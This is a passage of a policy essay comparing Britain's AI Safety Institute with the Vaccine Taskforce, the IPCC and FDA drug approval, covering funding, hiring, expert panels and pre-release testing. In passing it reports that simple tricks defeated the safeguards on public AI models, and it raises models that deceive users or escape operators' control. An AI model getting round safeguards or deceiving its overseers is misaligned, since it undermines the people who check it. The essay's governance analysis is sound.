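Both bodies needed to work quickly, but for different reasons. In 2020 people were dying every day, so each week saved had obvious value, and the taskforce could save time by paying companies to manufacture a vaccine while they were still testing it. The taskforce was also temporary. The government announced in June 2022 that it would close, and passed its functions to permanent bodies. An AI testing body has to be quick every time a company finishes a new model, for as long as companies keep making them. Its first deadline was the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which the government had set itself. A six-month emergency can draw busy people away from their careers and persuade the Treasury to hurry, but it is harder to keep that up for years.

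The analogy is weaker on uncertainty. In 2020 officials knew they wanted a vaccine and had a list of about 190 candidates. They did not know which would work, so it made sense to buy several. Hogarth's team did not know which dangers would turn out to be real, or which tests would detect them. It could fund several lines of research at once, but no trial would show within a few months which had been worth the money. Blair and Hague accepted some of this elsewhere in their paper, writing that AI's progress could not be predicted precisely, "unlike in the cases of climate change or Covid-19".

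Both taskforces depended on companies, but vaccine makers had strong reasons to work with the Vaccine Taskforce. It was a customer with billions of pounds to spend, and it could also offer help with clinical trials and protection from lawsuits. The AI taskforce wanted companies to hand over unreleased models so that it could look for faults in them, and it had little money to offer. The April version of the AI taskforce, with its budget for infrastructure and procurement, would have been closer to the Vaccine Taskforce.

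Hogarth could offer AI companies the expertise of people in government who work on cyberattacks and biological attacks. Without that expertise, the companies had been trying to judge whether their models could help someone carry out such an attack. Hogarth put the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, on the taskforce's advisory board alongside leading AI researchers. Access to government expertise gave developers a reason to cooperate, though probably a weaker one than a contract for 100 million vaccine doses.

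Blair and Hague also noted that the Vaccine Taskforce had a clear mission, while its AI counterpart would first have to find out which problems it could help with. This difference matters because ministers wanted to copy the way the Vaccine Taskforce delegated authority to an outsider. Ministers can do that safely when it will soon be plain whether the outsider has succeeded. If nobody can say what success would look like, they are relying on the outsider's judgement with no easy way to check it. Blair and Hague proposed an exploratory phase, after which the taskforce would choose its priorities, get the prime minister's approval and become more like the Vaccine Taskforce. Hogarth moved faster. He told the Lords that he was starting with risks to national security and would turn to AI's opportunities later, but in November the government gave the work on opportunities to the rest of his department.

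They also thought the AI taskforce would need far more contact with the rest of government than the Vaccine Taskforce did. The AI taskforce's links with the intelligence agencies show that it did need such contact, but they underestimated how much the Vaccine Taskforce had needed it too. Jones told the inquiry that the Vaccine Taskforce "did not operate in a silo". Four departments had ministers on its spending panel, and the health department and the NHS had to vaccinate people. The taskforce even needed help from Public Health England to buy vaccines legally, because that agency already held the necessary licence. Public Health England's complaint suggests that the taskforce's work suffered when it kept other agencies at a distance.

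The paper's list of likenesses omits an important one that it discusses elsewhere. In both 2020 and 2023, the people who best understood the technology worked in industry, and few were in the civil service. Bingham used her contacts to recruit people who had developed vaccines for a living. An AI taskforce led by a well-connected outsider might recruit AI experts the same way, and this part of the analogy is stronger than any likeness on the list.

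### Proof and an outside judge

Two further differences weaken the analogy more. One is that a vaccine can be shown to work. Researchers give it to thousands of volunteers, give thousands of others a placebo, and count how many in each group fall ill. The buyer can judge from the result whether the money was well spent, and officials can later estimate how many deaths the vaccine prevented.

Nothing comparable exists for an AI evaluation. Testers who get a model to help with a cyberattack learn that it can, but if they fail, they may simply not have tried the right approach. Nobody can count the attacks that a government body prevented by testing a model. A future review of the institute could check whether its findings were accurate and whether companies acted on them, but it could not produce a figure like the 128,000 deaths in the auditors' report.

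A separate body, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, decided whether each vaccine the Vaccine Taskforce bought was safe and effective enough to use. The taskforce had a strong interest in the vaccines succeeding, because it had agreed to pay hundreds of millions of pounds for them in advance. Separating the two roles made it acceptable for the taskforce to back unproven products, since the regulator would stop an unsafe or ineffective one before it reached patients.

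Frontier AI had no such regulator in 2023. The institute's job was closer to the regulator's than to the taskforce's, since it examined products that others had made, but it had no power to refuse approval. Ministers had modelled it on the taskforce, a buyer that relied on speed and a willingness to take risks, but an examiner also needs independence and the patience to keep examining.

### The freedoms sought and the freedoms granted

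Blair and Hague wanted the AI taskforce to have "Vaccine Taskforce-level freedoms", with new legislation if necessary. They asked for strong protection from Treasury processes and independence from the way the Treasury assesses business cases. They reasoned that a business case requires officials to say in advance what a project will deliver, but researchers can't know what they will discover.

That is a fair point about research, but Blair and Hague were asking for more freedom than the Vaccine Taskforce ever had. The taskforce wrote full business cases throughout, and Jones stressed that it "was not independent from Government".

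| | Vaccine Taskforce, 2020 | Blair and Hague's proposal, June 2023 | AI taskforce, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Biotechnology investor, unpaid, full-time for about seven months | A leader whom the prime minister directly empowers | Technology investor, unpaid, alongside his other work |
| Reporting line | Prime minister | Prime minister | Prime minister and technology secretary |
| Spending | Full business cases, higher limits, decisions in days | Independence from the Treasury's assessment of business cases | Same Treasury controls as other departmental spending |
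| Budget | £5.2 billion approved in September 2020 | More than £100 million | Initial £100 million |
| Recruitment | Outside experts alongside civil servants | Authority to build its own team | Outside researchers alongside civil servants |

In the progress report that called it a start-up, the Frontier AI Taskforce said that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government", including Treasury controls. Hogarth's reporting line and his status as an outsider came from the vaccine model, or at least closely matched it. There is much less evidence of the "delegated authority" that ministers had promised in June. The report described no equivalent of the higher spending limits or seven-day decisions that had distinguished the Vaccine Taskforce from other parts of government.

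This may have mattered less than it seems. The Vaccine Taskforce needed faster approval because it was signing contracts worth hundreds of millions of pounds while other countries competed for the same doses. A single vaccine investment had to go to the panel of ministers once it reached £150 million, which was more than the AI taskforce's entire initial budget.

The two budgets also had different purposes. In 2020 auditors expected the Vaccine Taskforce to spend £91 million on running costs up to 2022–23, and billions more on vaccines and factories. Hogarth's £100 million was about the size of those running costs, and he had no comparable budget for purchases. When the Lords asked how he would spend the £100 million, he said most would go on recruiting AI researchers.

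### Hiring as the first result

The model seems to have worked for recruitment. In June 2023 Hogarth found only one frontier AI researcher in the department, Nitarshan Rajkumar, an adviser who had paused his PhD to join. On 12 September Hogarth told the Lords that he had ten people with real frontier expertise. Baroness Harding remarked that £100 million "does buy you quite a lot of them", and he asked in reply how many he should have. He explained that some of the people he wanted could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector.

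At the end of October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce reported that its research team had tripled. The following February Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, counted 23 technical researchers and set a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Three months later the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number at more than 30. The total has since passed 100.

The Vaccine Taskforce grew faster than the AI body. About eight months after its creation, it had the equivalent of 202 full-time staff, about 80 of them from outside the civil service, while the AI body had 23 technical researchers at the same stage. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the vaccine total includes administrators and lawyers, but the gap fits the difference in circumstances. Experts who joined the Vaccine Taskforce could expect to help end a national emergency within months and then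 return to industry, whereas AI researchers were giving up very large salaries for work with no obvious end.

Hogarth measured progress by his team's combined years of experience, which he called the institute's "core KPI", or key performance indicator. He put the total at more than 50 years in September 2023, 150 by November and 168 in January 2024. This is a sensible measure for a new organisation whose scarcest resource is skilled people, but it tracks what went into the institute, whereas Bingham's targets were for what the public would receive, such as enough doses for the people at highest risk.

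By February 2024, within its first year, the institute had begun testing AI models before their release. Nine leading AI companies had agreed at the Bletchley summit to work with governments on testing. In May the institute announced an office in San Francisco and released Inspect, a free software library that anyone can use to evaluate AI models. It also published test results showing that even basic tricks could get past the safeguards of publicly available models.

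The institute's size, its £66 million a year and its continued access to unreleased models are reasonable evidence that an outside chair with the prime minister's support could build a competent technical team inside the British civil service, but weaker evidence that the team has made anyone safer. Most of the early figures come from Hogarth's own progress reports, whereas independent auditors examined the Vaccine Taskforce while it was still signing contracts. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, said in December 2020 that the government had worked "quickly and effectively" to secure access to vaccines. The closest equivalent in Hogarth's February 2024 report is a set of quotations from AI industry figures praising what the institute might achieve. They include the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies whose models the institute exists to test.

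### What "start-up" leaves out

The start-up comparison describes Hogarth's style of work reasonably well. He hired quickly, concentrated on a few problems and released early versions. He told the Lords that building companies had taught him that "focus matters". In May 2024 he wrote that the institute had built its capacity "and now we ship", and he listed its testing, software and work on the international science report as products.

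But a start-up finds out quickly if nobody wants its product, because it runs out of money. The institute lacks that feedback because the government funds it and it gives its work away. Developers may welcome free expert testing, and researchers may use Inspect, but their enthusiasm would not show whether the testing protects the public, and a developer might even prefer a tester that found fewer problems.

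Most start-ups fail, and their investors plan for this by backing many at once. The Vaccine Taskforce planned for failure in a similar way. Officials estimated their chances of success numerically, bought several vaccines and accepted that they might have to write off some of the money. In 2023 the government backed a single AI taskforce and gave no such estimate. Its promise of funding to the end of the decade required the institute to show that it still needed the money, but not that its work was good. A testing body can also fail without anyone noticing, because a dangerous ability it misses may never be exploited.

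A public body owes explanations that a private company can refuse, because taxpayers don't choose to put their money at risk as investors do. Hogarth, for example, had invested in some of the AI companies that his taskforce would deal with. He told the Lords that he had reviewed every investment with the department's top civil servant and agreed to sell the problematic ones, at some cost to himself. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, thanked him for taking on the role but suggested that the government should publish the steps it had taken, which he said he would welcome. Bingham had faced similar questions in 2020. Her firm agreed not to invest in COVID-19 vaccine companies while she was chair, although the sector was booming.

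In a progress report from the same period, Hogarth praised Ollie Ilott, the civil servant who directed the taskforce, for his "General Groves" energy. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Hogarth was only complimenting a colleague on his drive, and the remark shouldn't count as an argument for the taskforce's design. As an institutional precedent, the Manhattan Project would be alarming, since Groves's job was to build the bomb as fast as possible and with very little public scrutiny. The comparison is also odd in a report that ends with an assurance that the Treasury's normal controls apply.

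The Lords also heard doubts about a small expert unit at the centre of government. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had worked at Amazon, supported the taskforce but said that a separate central team can absorb technical knowledge quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of the organisation. Teams close to the people doing the everyday work, he said, are more likely to solve the problems those people have. Harding worried that the advisory board had no ethicist and that AI researchers alone could not design good protections. Hogarth pointed to the board's national security experts and to a practising GP, and asked for patience because he had been in the job for eleven weeks.

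Stowell also asked Hogarth what the British public would get for its £100 million. He said he would feel he had done a good job if the average person felt safer and saw some concrete improvement in daily life. Improving daily life had been the point of the taskforce in April, but it was no longer part of the institute's remit in November. Making people feel safer is an awkward goal for a body that looks for faults. The test results the institute published the following May showed that simple tricks could defeat the safeguards on popular AI models, which was useful to know but unlikely to make anyone feel safer.

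## The climate panel and agreement on the science

British ministers used the Vaccine Taskforce as a model for building expertise inside one government. To get many governments to agree about AI, they looked to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses what scientists know about global warming. Sunak said the IPCC inspired an international report on AI, for which the AI Safety Institute would provide the secretariat.

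### Sunak's argument

In his speech of 26 October 2023, Sunak reached his proposal in four steps:

1. Countries have no shared understanding of the risks from AI.
2. Without one, they "cannot hope to work together" to address those risks.
3. Governments set up the IPCC to reach an international scientific consensus.
4. So the countries and organisations at the Bletchley Park summit should nominate a global panel of experts, which would publish a report on the state of AI science.

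The claim that cooperation needs a shared understanding has some support. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call shared science a necessary precondition for the progress countries made on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, but add that it doesn't guarantee cooperation. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist whom Britain chose to chair the report, likewise said that countries had to establish "the scientific lay of the land" before they could start collaborating (*Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, an announcement by Mila, the research institute he founded).

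Yet every country at the summit, including the United States and China, signed a statement about AI's risks on 1 November, before Bengio's team had written anything. According to the UK government's transcript of his speech the next day, Sunak said that the world had lacked a shared understanding "until this week", so he apparently thought the statement had supplied one. The report's remaining job was to keep this understanding up to date as the technology changed. The IPCC is a strange model for that job, since its full assessments take at least five years.

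### A reason to act or a reason to wait

Sunak also said in October that Britain's answer to AI was "not to rush to regulate", partly because the technology was still so poorly understood. He gave the same reason for creating the expert panel.

Two technology executives had made the same connection a week earlier. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Mustafa Suleyman (2023) and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt warned against charging "head first into over-regulating" while lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of AI. They proposed an International Panel on AI Safety, which would regularly assess what AI models could do, what risks they posed and where they might be in three years. A longer version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), followed on 27 October. Its seven authors included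 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Suleyman also ran an AI company at the time, so both men had a commercial interest in how soon governments regulated AI.

These proposals came from advocates. In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* had already suggested a "Commission on Frontier AI" and listed the IPCC as a possible model, alongside the scientific bodies for biodiversity and the ozone layer. Sunak may have taken the idea from this discussion, but the order of dates doesn't prove it.

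The history of climate policy gives little support to waiting for a consensus. In the IPCC's first report, in 1990, scientists wrote that it would probably take a decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally. Governments signed the UN's climate convention two years later, before agreement on the science was complete. The evidence has become much stronger since then, but global emissions have risen, so agreement has not been enough to make governments do what the science implied.

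Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used the same history to argue for speed. He said that the world had taken too long to coordinate its response to climate change and must not repeat that delay with AI (DailyAI, *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis*, 2023). In comments on the summit published by the University of Oxford (2023), one academic asked why governments were so reluctant to regulate when they already knew about AI's present risks and had ways to address them.

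At Bletchley, the IPCC precedent supported immediate work on the science and left the harder decisions for later. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that every country welcomed the report, and lists more ambitious ideas that participants put off to future summits, such as giving companies' voluntary commitments a legal basis. Sunak did not say in either speech what the experts would have to find before Britain should legislate. The IPCC offered no model for setting that threshold, because it doesn't tell governments when they know enough to act.

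### How the IPCC reaches agreement

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008), thousands of experts take part in its assessments, which come out every five to seven years. The experts summarise existing research and do no new studies for the assessments. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) counts six main assessments in 37 years.

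The procedures of the IPCC (2013) give governments a part in almost every stage. Participants in a preliminary meeting draft an outline, and member governments decide whether to go ahead and, if so, agree on the scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. Elected officials of the IPCC's working groups choose authors from these nominations, and can add experts they know from published work. They look for a range of scientific views and authors from both rich and poor countries.

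IPCC authors write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed research. Outside experts get at least six weeks to comment on it. The authors then revise the draft and send it to governments and experts, who get at least eight weeks to comment. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors to help keep it balanced and complete. When the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the earlier drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see which objections the authors rejected.

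The most unusual stage is the approval of the Summary for Policymakers, a short version of the report for governments. After a further round of written comments, government delegates meet the scientists and go through the summary line by line until they agree. The scientists are there to keep the changes consistent with the full report, according to the IPCC's factsheet on approval (2024). Governments accept the full report without debating every line. For the synthesis report that ends each cycle, delegates can spend five to seven working days on a summary of five to ten pages and a longer text of 30 to 50 pages.

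This laborious process gives the IPCC much of its political weight. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, argue that it makes governments active participants and gives them ownership of the summary. A country can't easily dispute a sentence it has already agreed to. Researchers at the German policy institute SWP (2025) add that delegates at UN climate talks usually don't question the approved view.

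Approval also lets governments weaken the text. During the session on the latest synthesis report, Finland wanted the summary to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

### What the AI report copied

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set the terms for the report on 2 November, and all of them resemble the IPCC's. Bengio and a group of academics would summarise the best existing research on frontier AI and identify priorities for further research, but would not produce new material or recommend policies or regulations. Countries at the summit would supply representatives for an advisory panel.

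Governments had a much smaller role, however. In his October speech, Sunak had described a panel of national nominees that would publish the report, but under the final terms the nominees only advised the people writing it. Pouget and colleagues note that Britain set the procedures alone and gave the chair full editorial control. The report did not need every country's agreement on every line, but national representatives could comment on drafts and record their disagreement, as Ireland's did in complaining that the interim report was "excessively negative" in tone.

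That made the report much faster to produce. Bengio's team presented the interim version in Seoul in May 2024, about six months after the summit. The first full edition of what became the International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025. An annual report was still too slow for some developments, so the team published two short updates in autumn 2025, before the second edition in February 2026.

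The IPCC precedent probably had some influence on the expert panel. The timing is good evidence of this, because Sunak named the IPCC when he first proposed the panel. The design is slightly weaker evidence. The panel's ban on policy recommendations and its national nominees both have counterparts in the IPCC, but any cautious government might have chosen the same features for a scientific review.

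Suleyman and Schmidt's version resembled the IPCC less than its title implied. They wanted computer scientists and researchers to lead the panel "rather than political appointees or diplomats", and the longer proposal made minimal entanglement with politics a design principle. They admired the IPCC for summarising research without making policy, but they left out government approval, the step that makes the IPCC's findings hard for governments to disown.

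### Whether AI meets the IPCC's conditions

Climate scientists had a well-understood mechanism. Around 1860 John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb heat, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius estimated how much warming extra carbon dioxide would cause. In 1988 scientists still disagreed about the speed and extent of warming, but they could use the same physics to investigate it.

AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting whether a new model will deceive its users or escape its operators' control. Some experts doubt that the worst outcomes are possible. The field also has little practice at reaching consensus because, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* points out, little had depended on it before.

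This difference is serious, but a panel on AI can still be useful. The IPCC's rules require authors to describe competing views that have significant scientific support and to use a standard vocabulary for uncertainty. An AI panel can do the same. Governments would then learn what researchers disagree about and why, even without the consensus Sunak hoped for.

Access to evidence is a harder problem. National weather services share their measurements, and independent groups can check one another's estimates of how much the world has warmed. But AI companies hold much of the latest information about what models can do and how people use them. The interim report drew only on published sources and could not include confidential or classified data. The published work was also less settled than an IPCC author would expect, because AI researchers often release important results without waiting for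 peer review.

Suleyman and Schmidt thought a trusted panel could persuade companies to share more information, and the longer proposal promised to protect the companies' intellectual property. This arrangement could give the panel better evidence, but outsiders could not check conclusions based on that evidence. Companies could also choose which results to hand over. Climate scientists can largely avoid these problems because no company owns the record of atmospheric temperatures.

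### The pace of change

The climate warms by a few tenths of a degree each decade, so a six-year-old assessment is still mostly a good guide. AI changes much faster. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months.

At that rate, task length doubles about 2.6 times a year (12 ÷ 4.7), so if models could manage a one-hour task in January, they could manage a six-hour task by the following January. An IPCC cycle lasts six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. That is long enough for 15 to 18 doublings. After six years, the one-hour task would have grown to about 41,000 hours, or some 20 years of full-time work.

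This is only an illustration, since nobody should expect the trend to continue unchanged for six years, and hacking is just one of the abilities a report on AI would cover. But the estimate was not obviously too high, because later models exceeded it.

The IPCC's comment periods alone would cause problems. The IPCC allows at least six weeks for experts, eight for governments and experts together, and another eight for governments to comment on the summary. The total is 22 weeks, or about five months, which is slightly longer than the estimated doubling time and doesn't include the writing or the approval meeting.

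When Britain announced the report, Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the University of Oxford that the report could play a role like the IPCC's, but that success would depend on producing findings more quickly. The 2025 updates partly achieved this. Parts of the subject also change more slowly than the models do. Advice about how companies should report accidents, for example, may last for years, although a table of the best model's abilities may be out of date when it is published.

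### The United Nations panel

The UN took longer to create its own body and copied a different mix of the IPCC's features. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They summarise existing research in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they don't cover military AI. The panel's leaders answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution gives governments no power to approve the report.

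António Guterres said there were more than 2,600 candidates for the AI panel, in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The secretary-general recommended the members, and the General Assembly appointed them. The members elected two chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Guterres opened their first meeting in March 2026 and told them that they were in "a race against time" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). They published a preliminary report on 1 July.

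| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate science, effects and responses | Capabilities and risks of the most advanced general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI |
| How experts are chosen | IPCC officials choose authors, largely from government and observer nominations | Britain chose the chair; academics write, national representatives advise | General Assembly appoints members recommended by the secretary-general |
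| Policy recommendations | None | None | None |
| Final say on the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair | The panel; no government approval |
| Frequency | Every five to seven years | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with optional briefs on particular topics |

Pouget and colleagues had recommended almost the opposite arrangement in 2024. They wanted the UN to use its large membership, involve governments closely as the IPCC does, and accept a reporting cycle of several years, while a separate, smaller scientific body reported on advanced AI every year. They warned that a purely scientific UN process could weaken the discussion of risk without gaining the political support that government involvement brings.

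Other advocates looked for a compromise. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council approve each report, by consensus if possible and by a two-thirds majority if not. This would give the report formal backing without letting a single country block a sentence, as one can at the IPCC.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the bloc had wanted governments to have a limited channel for guiding the AI panel. Richer countries strongly opposed any route for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on the panel's working methods, so they passed a vague resolution that left those methods out.

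The panel's findings also complicate Sunak's case for understanding AI before regulating it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* says that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. If that is right, governments can't wait for a consensus like the one climate scientists built over decades. They have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, which is a political judgement that a scientific panel can't make for them.

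### Objections to an "IPCC for AI"

Some critics distrust the experts. When Suleyman and Schmidt published their proposal, Spiked's *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023) agreed that politicians needed to understand AI before managing it, but complained that experts themselves were making some of the most outlandish claims. On this view, a panel of those experts would give alarmism official status. A good review process offers some protection because authors have to respond to people who disagree with them, but it works only if those who choose the authors and reviewers include real sceptics.

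The opposite worry is that a panel would play down the dangers. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked that the IPCC draws on many independently developed models. But they noted that its need for consensus exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and that it has tended to understate the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. AI developers and their home countries would have similar reasons to prefer reassuring conclusions.

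Leaving out line-by-line approval removes governments' easiest opportunity to apply that pressure, but it does less to limit pressure from companies. Oweke counted four people among the UN panel's 40 members whose primary jobs were at large American technology firms. The General Assembly requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure doesn't eliminate the conflicts. Excluding everyone with industry ties would make it harder for the panel to get the knowledge it needs, because so much of it is inside the companies.

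Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's attempt to sound neutral in its preliminary report led it to define AI in a way that leaves out the people who develop and train it. Governments that adopt the definition may pay too little attention to those people's responsibility for harm. He acknowledges that the report elsewhere identifies decisions about design and deployment as the main causes of harm. His criticism applies to any panel that hopes to avoid politics by not recommending policies, since its choice of definitions and topics can still favour some policies over others.

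Independence from governments also has drawbacks, and the UN panel has already faced some of them. The Inquirer quoted a US official named Lovelace as saying that America would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. Lovelace also criticised how the UN had chosen the panel's members. The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies. If the panel had required IPCC-style approval from governments, US delegates might have obstructed it for years, but they would also have had to say exactly which findings they disputed.

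When Guterres launched the July report, he told governments "Do not wait" and added, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026). No government had approved the text line by line, so any of them can still reply that the findings are those of 40 individuals. A government that had approved it would find his statement hard to dispute.

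## Drug regulators and approval before release

Unlike the Vaccine Taskforce or the climate panel, a drug regulator can stop a company from selling its product. New medicines generally need pre-market approval, which means they cannot be sold until a regulator has accepted evidence of their safety. In 2023 several advocates wanted a similar rule for frontier AI, usually modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The British and American governments agreed that someone other than the developer should test AI models, but they did not give their institutes the power to block a release.

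### Who made the comparison

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, made the most explicit comparison with drug regulation when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He wanted a new federal agency that could review AI systems before release, monitor them in use and recall faulty ones. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for details, he asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any widespread deployment, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023).

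Marcus (2023) gave more detail the following month in *Replies to Senate Queries*, proposing that large deployments go through something like the clinical trials for new medicines. A company would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that its system is safe, and outside experts could demand more data or further safeguards. Small research deployments might only need to register. He suggested the FDA's organisation chart as a starting point for designing the agency, though he said he was no expert on how regulators are structured.

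Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the same subcommittee in July that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release. He compared the models to cars and airplanes rather than drugs. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed licences for high-risk AI development among the ideas he thought were gaining bipartisan support (Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*). Neither witness spoke for a government, and Blumenthal spoke as one senator about laws he hoped to write.

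Ian Hogarth called for more oversight in the *Financial Times* in April 2023, two months before ministers appointed him to chair their AI taskforce. Longreads summarised his essay as a plea for AI companies to slow down, collaborate, invest in safety research and accept some government oversight. Other summaries say he cited the FDA, alongside a proposal for a shared laboratory. If he did, that is evidence of what he thought as a private investor, but it doesn't show that the government had drug regulation in mind when it hired him.

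In the two main texts that launched the institute, British ministers used ideas that fit drug regulation but did not name it. In his speech of 26 October, Sunak said AI companies should not be "marking their own homework" because they were competing to build the best models fastest. That argument and his aim that systems be safe before release fit drug regulation, but they also fit building inspection, so the speech is weak evidence that medicines influenced him. In its founding paper for the institute, the UK government lists food safety among its parallels but not medicines.

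### How drug approval works

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has written a history of the FDA's power over drugs. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. For a new drug in the United States, this works roughly as follows:

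1. The company tests the drug on animals. It then needs the FDA's permission to study it in people, so the regulator knows about the drug years before anyone can buy it.
2. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in people who have the disease. Researchers state in advance which result will decide whether a trial succeeded. This is the primary endpoint, and it might be the share of patients still alive after five years.
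3. The company submits a very large dossier with the trial results and information about manufacturing.
4. The regulator approves the drug or refuses it.
5. After approval, the regulator can order more trials, inspect factories, collect reports of side effects, change the warnings on the label or take the drug off the market.

The company bears the burden of proof throughout. It has to pay for the trials and persuade the regulator, and the drug stays off the market if the evidence is missing or unclear.

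The power to refuse approval also improves testing. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would gather on its own, so the company runs more trials and follows the regulator's methods more closely. The company also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust, because much of its future profit depends on drugs it has yet to submit. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, contrasts this incentive with the fines that large technology firms can treat as a routine business cost.

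Regulators have less influence once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of those commitments, or 31%. Some of the studies may have needed more time, but the figure suggests that companies work harder to meet a regulator's requirements before approval than after it.

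The FDA gradually acquired the power to approve drugs before sale. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but most drugs needed no prior approval. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required a safety review before sale. In 1962 it also required proof of effectiveness.

### Independent testing without a veto

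Like a drug regulator, the British institute has no stake in the success of the products it examines, but it has almost none of a drug regulator's power over companies.

| | Drug approval | AI Safety Institute at its founding |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the product | The company must provide the evidence | The company chooses whether to give access |
| Who runs the tests | The company, under the regulator's rules | The institute, alongside the company's own tests |
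| Standard | Evidence that the drug is safe and works for a stated use | No pass or fail |
| If the evidence is unclear | The drug stays off the market | The company may release the model |
| If the tests find a serious danger | The regulator can refuse approval | The institute can warn the company and ministers |
| After release | Reports of side effects, further trials, withdrawal | Possible further tests and a planned channel for reporting harms |

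Drug companies run their own trials, and the regulator judges the results. At the AI institute, the government does much of the testing itself but gives no verdict because, according to the founding paper, an evaluation is not a pass/fail test. "Marking their own homework" is therefore a slightly misleading description of the difference. An independent tester can still be useful because it may find a weakness that the developer missed, and the developer may fix it to avoid embarrassment or because its own staff are worried. But the institute has to rely on those motives, whereas a drug regulator can refuse approval.

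Sunak's doubt that anyone could yet write sensible AI laws was a reasonable argument for leaving out the veto. Even Amodei, who wanted compulsory tests, told the Senate that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy", and that it was hard to detect everything a system might do wrong without first releasing it widely. Without reliable tests, a regulator would have to guess which systems to block. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours seriously considering approval regulation for frontier AI, but recommends a series of preparatory steps before anyone applies it.

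On this view, the institute is developing the tests that a future regulator would need. The FDA's history partly supports this, because drug regulation depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics that took decades. But if Kapczynski is right that companies produce good evidence mainly because they can't sell without it, a government that waits for good evidence before it demands approval could wait a long time. Gradual reform is also risky if the first serious accident might be very large. Congress could learn from the deaths of 1937 and change the law, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst risks from AI, if they materialise, may be hard to recover from.

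### How well frontier AI fits the model

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for approval regulation of AI exist yet, though they don't rule it out. The two main obstacles they see are that a government would struggle to enforce rigorous testing and that nobody has established indicators of catastrophic risk comparable to the measurements drug regulators use.

The first difficulty is deciding what to approve. A drug company asks to sell a particular molecule for a particular condition. The FDA can regulate AI with a narrow purpose on the same basis, and by May 2024 it had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe*. But a general-purpose model might help the same user with a tax form, a love letter and a piece of malicious software. A regulator can't run a separate trial for every use, and a model that is safe for most uses may be dangerous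 for one.

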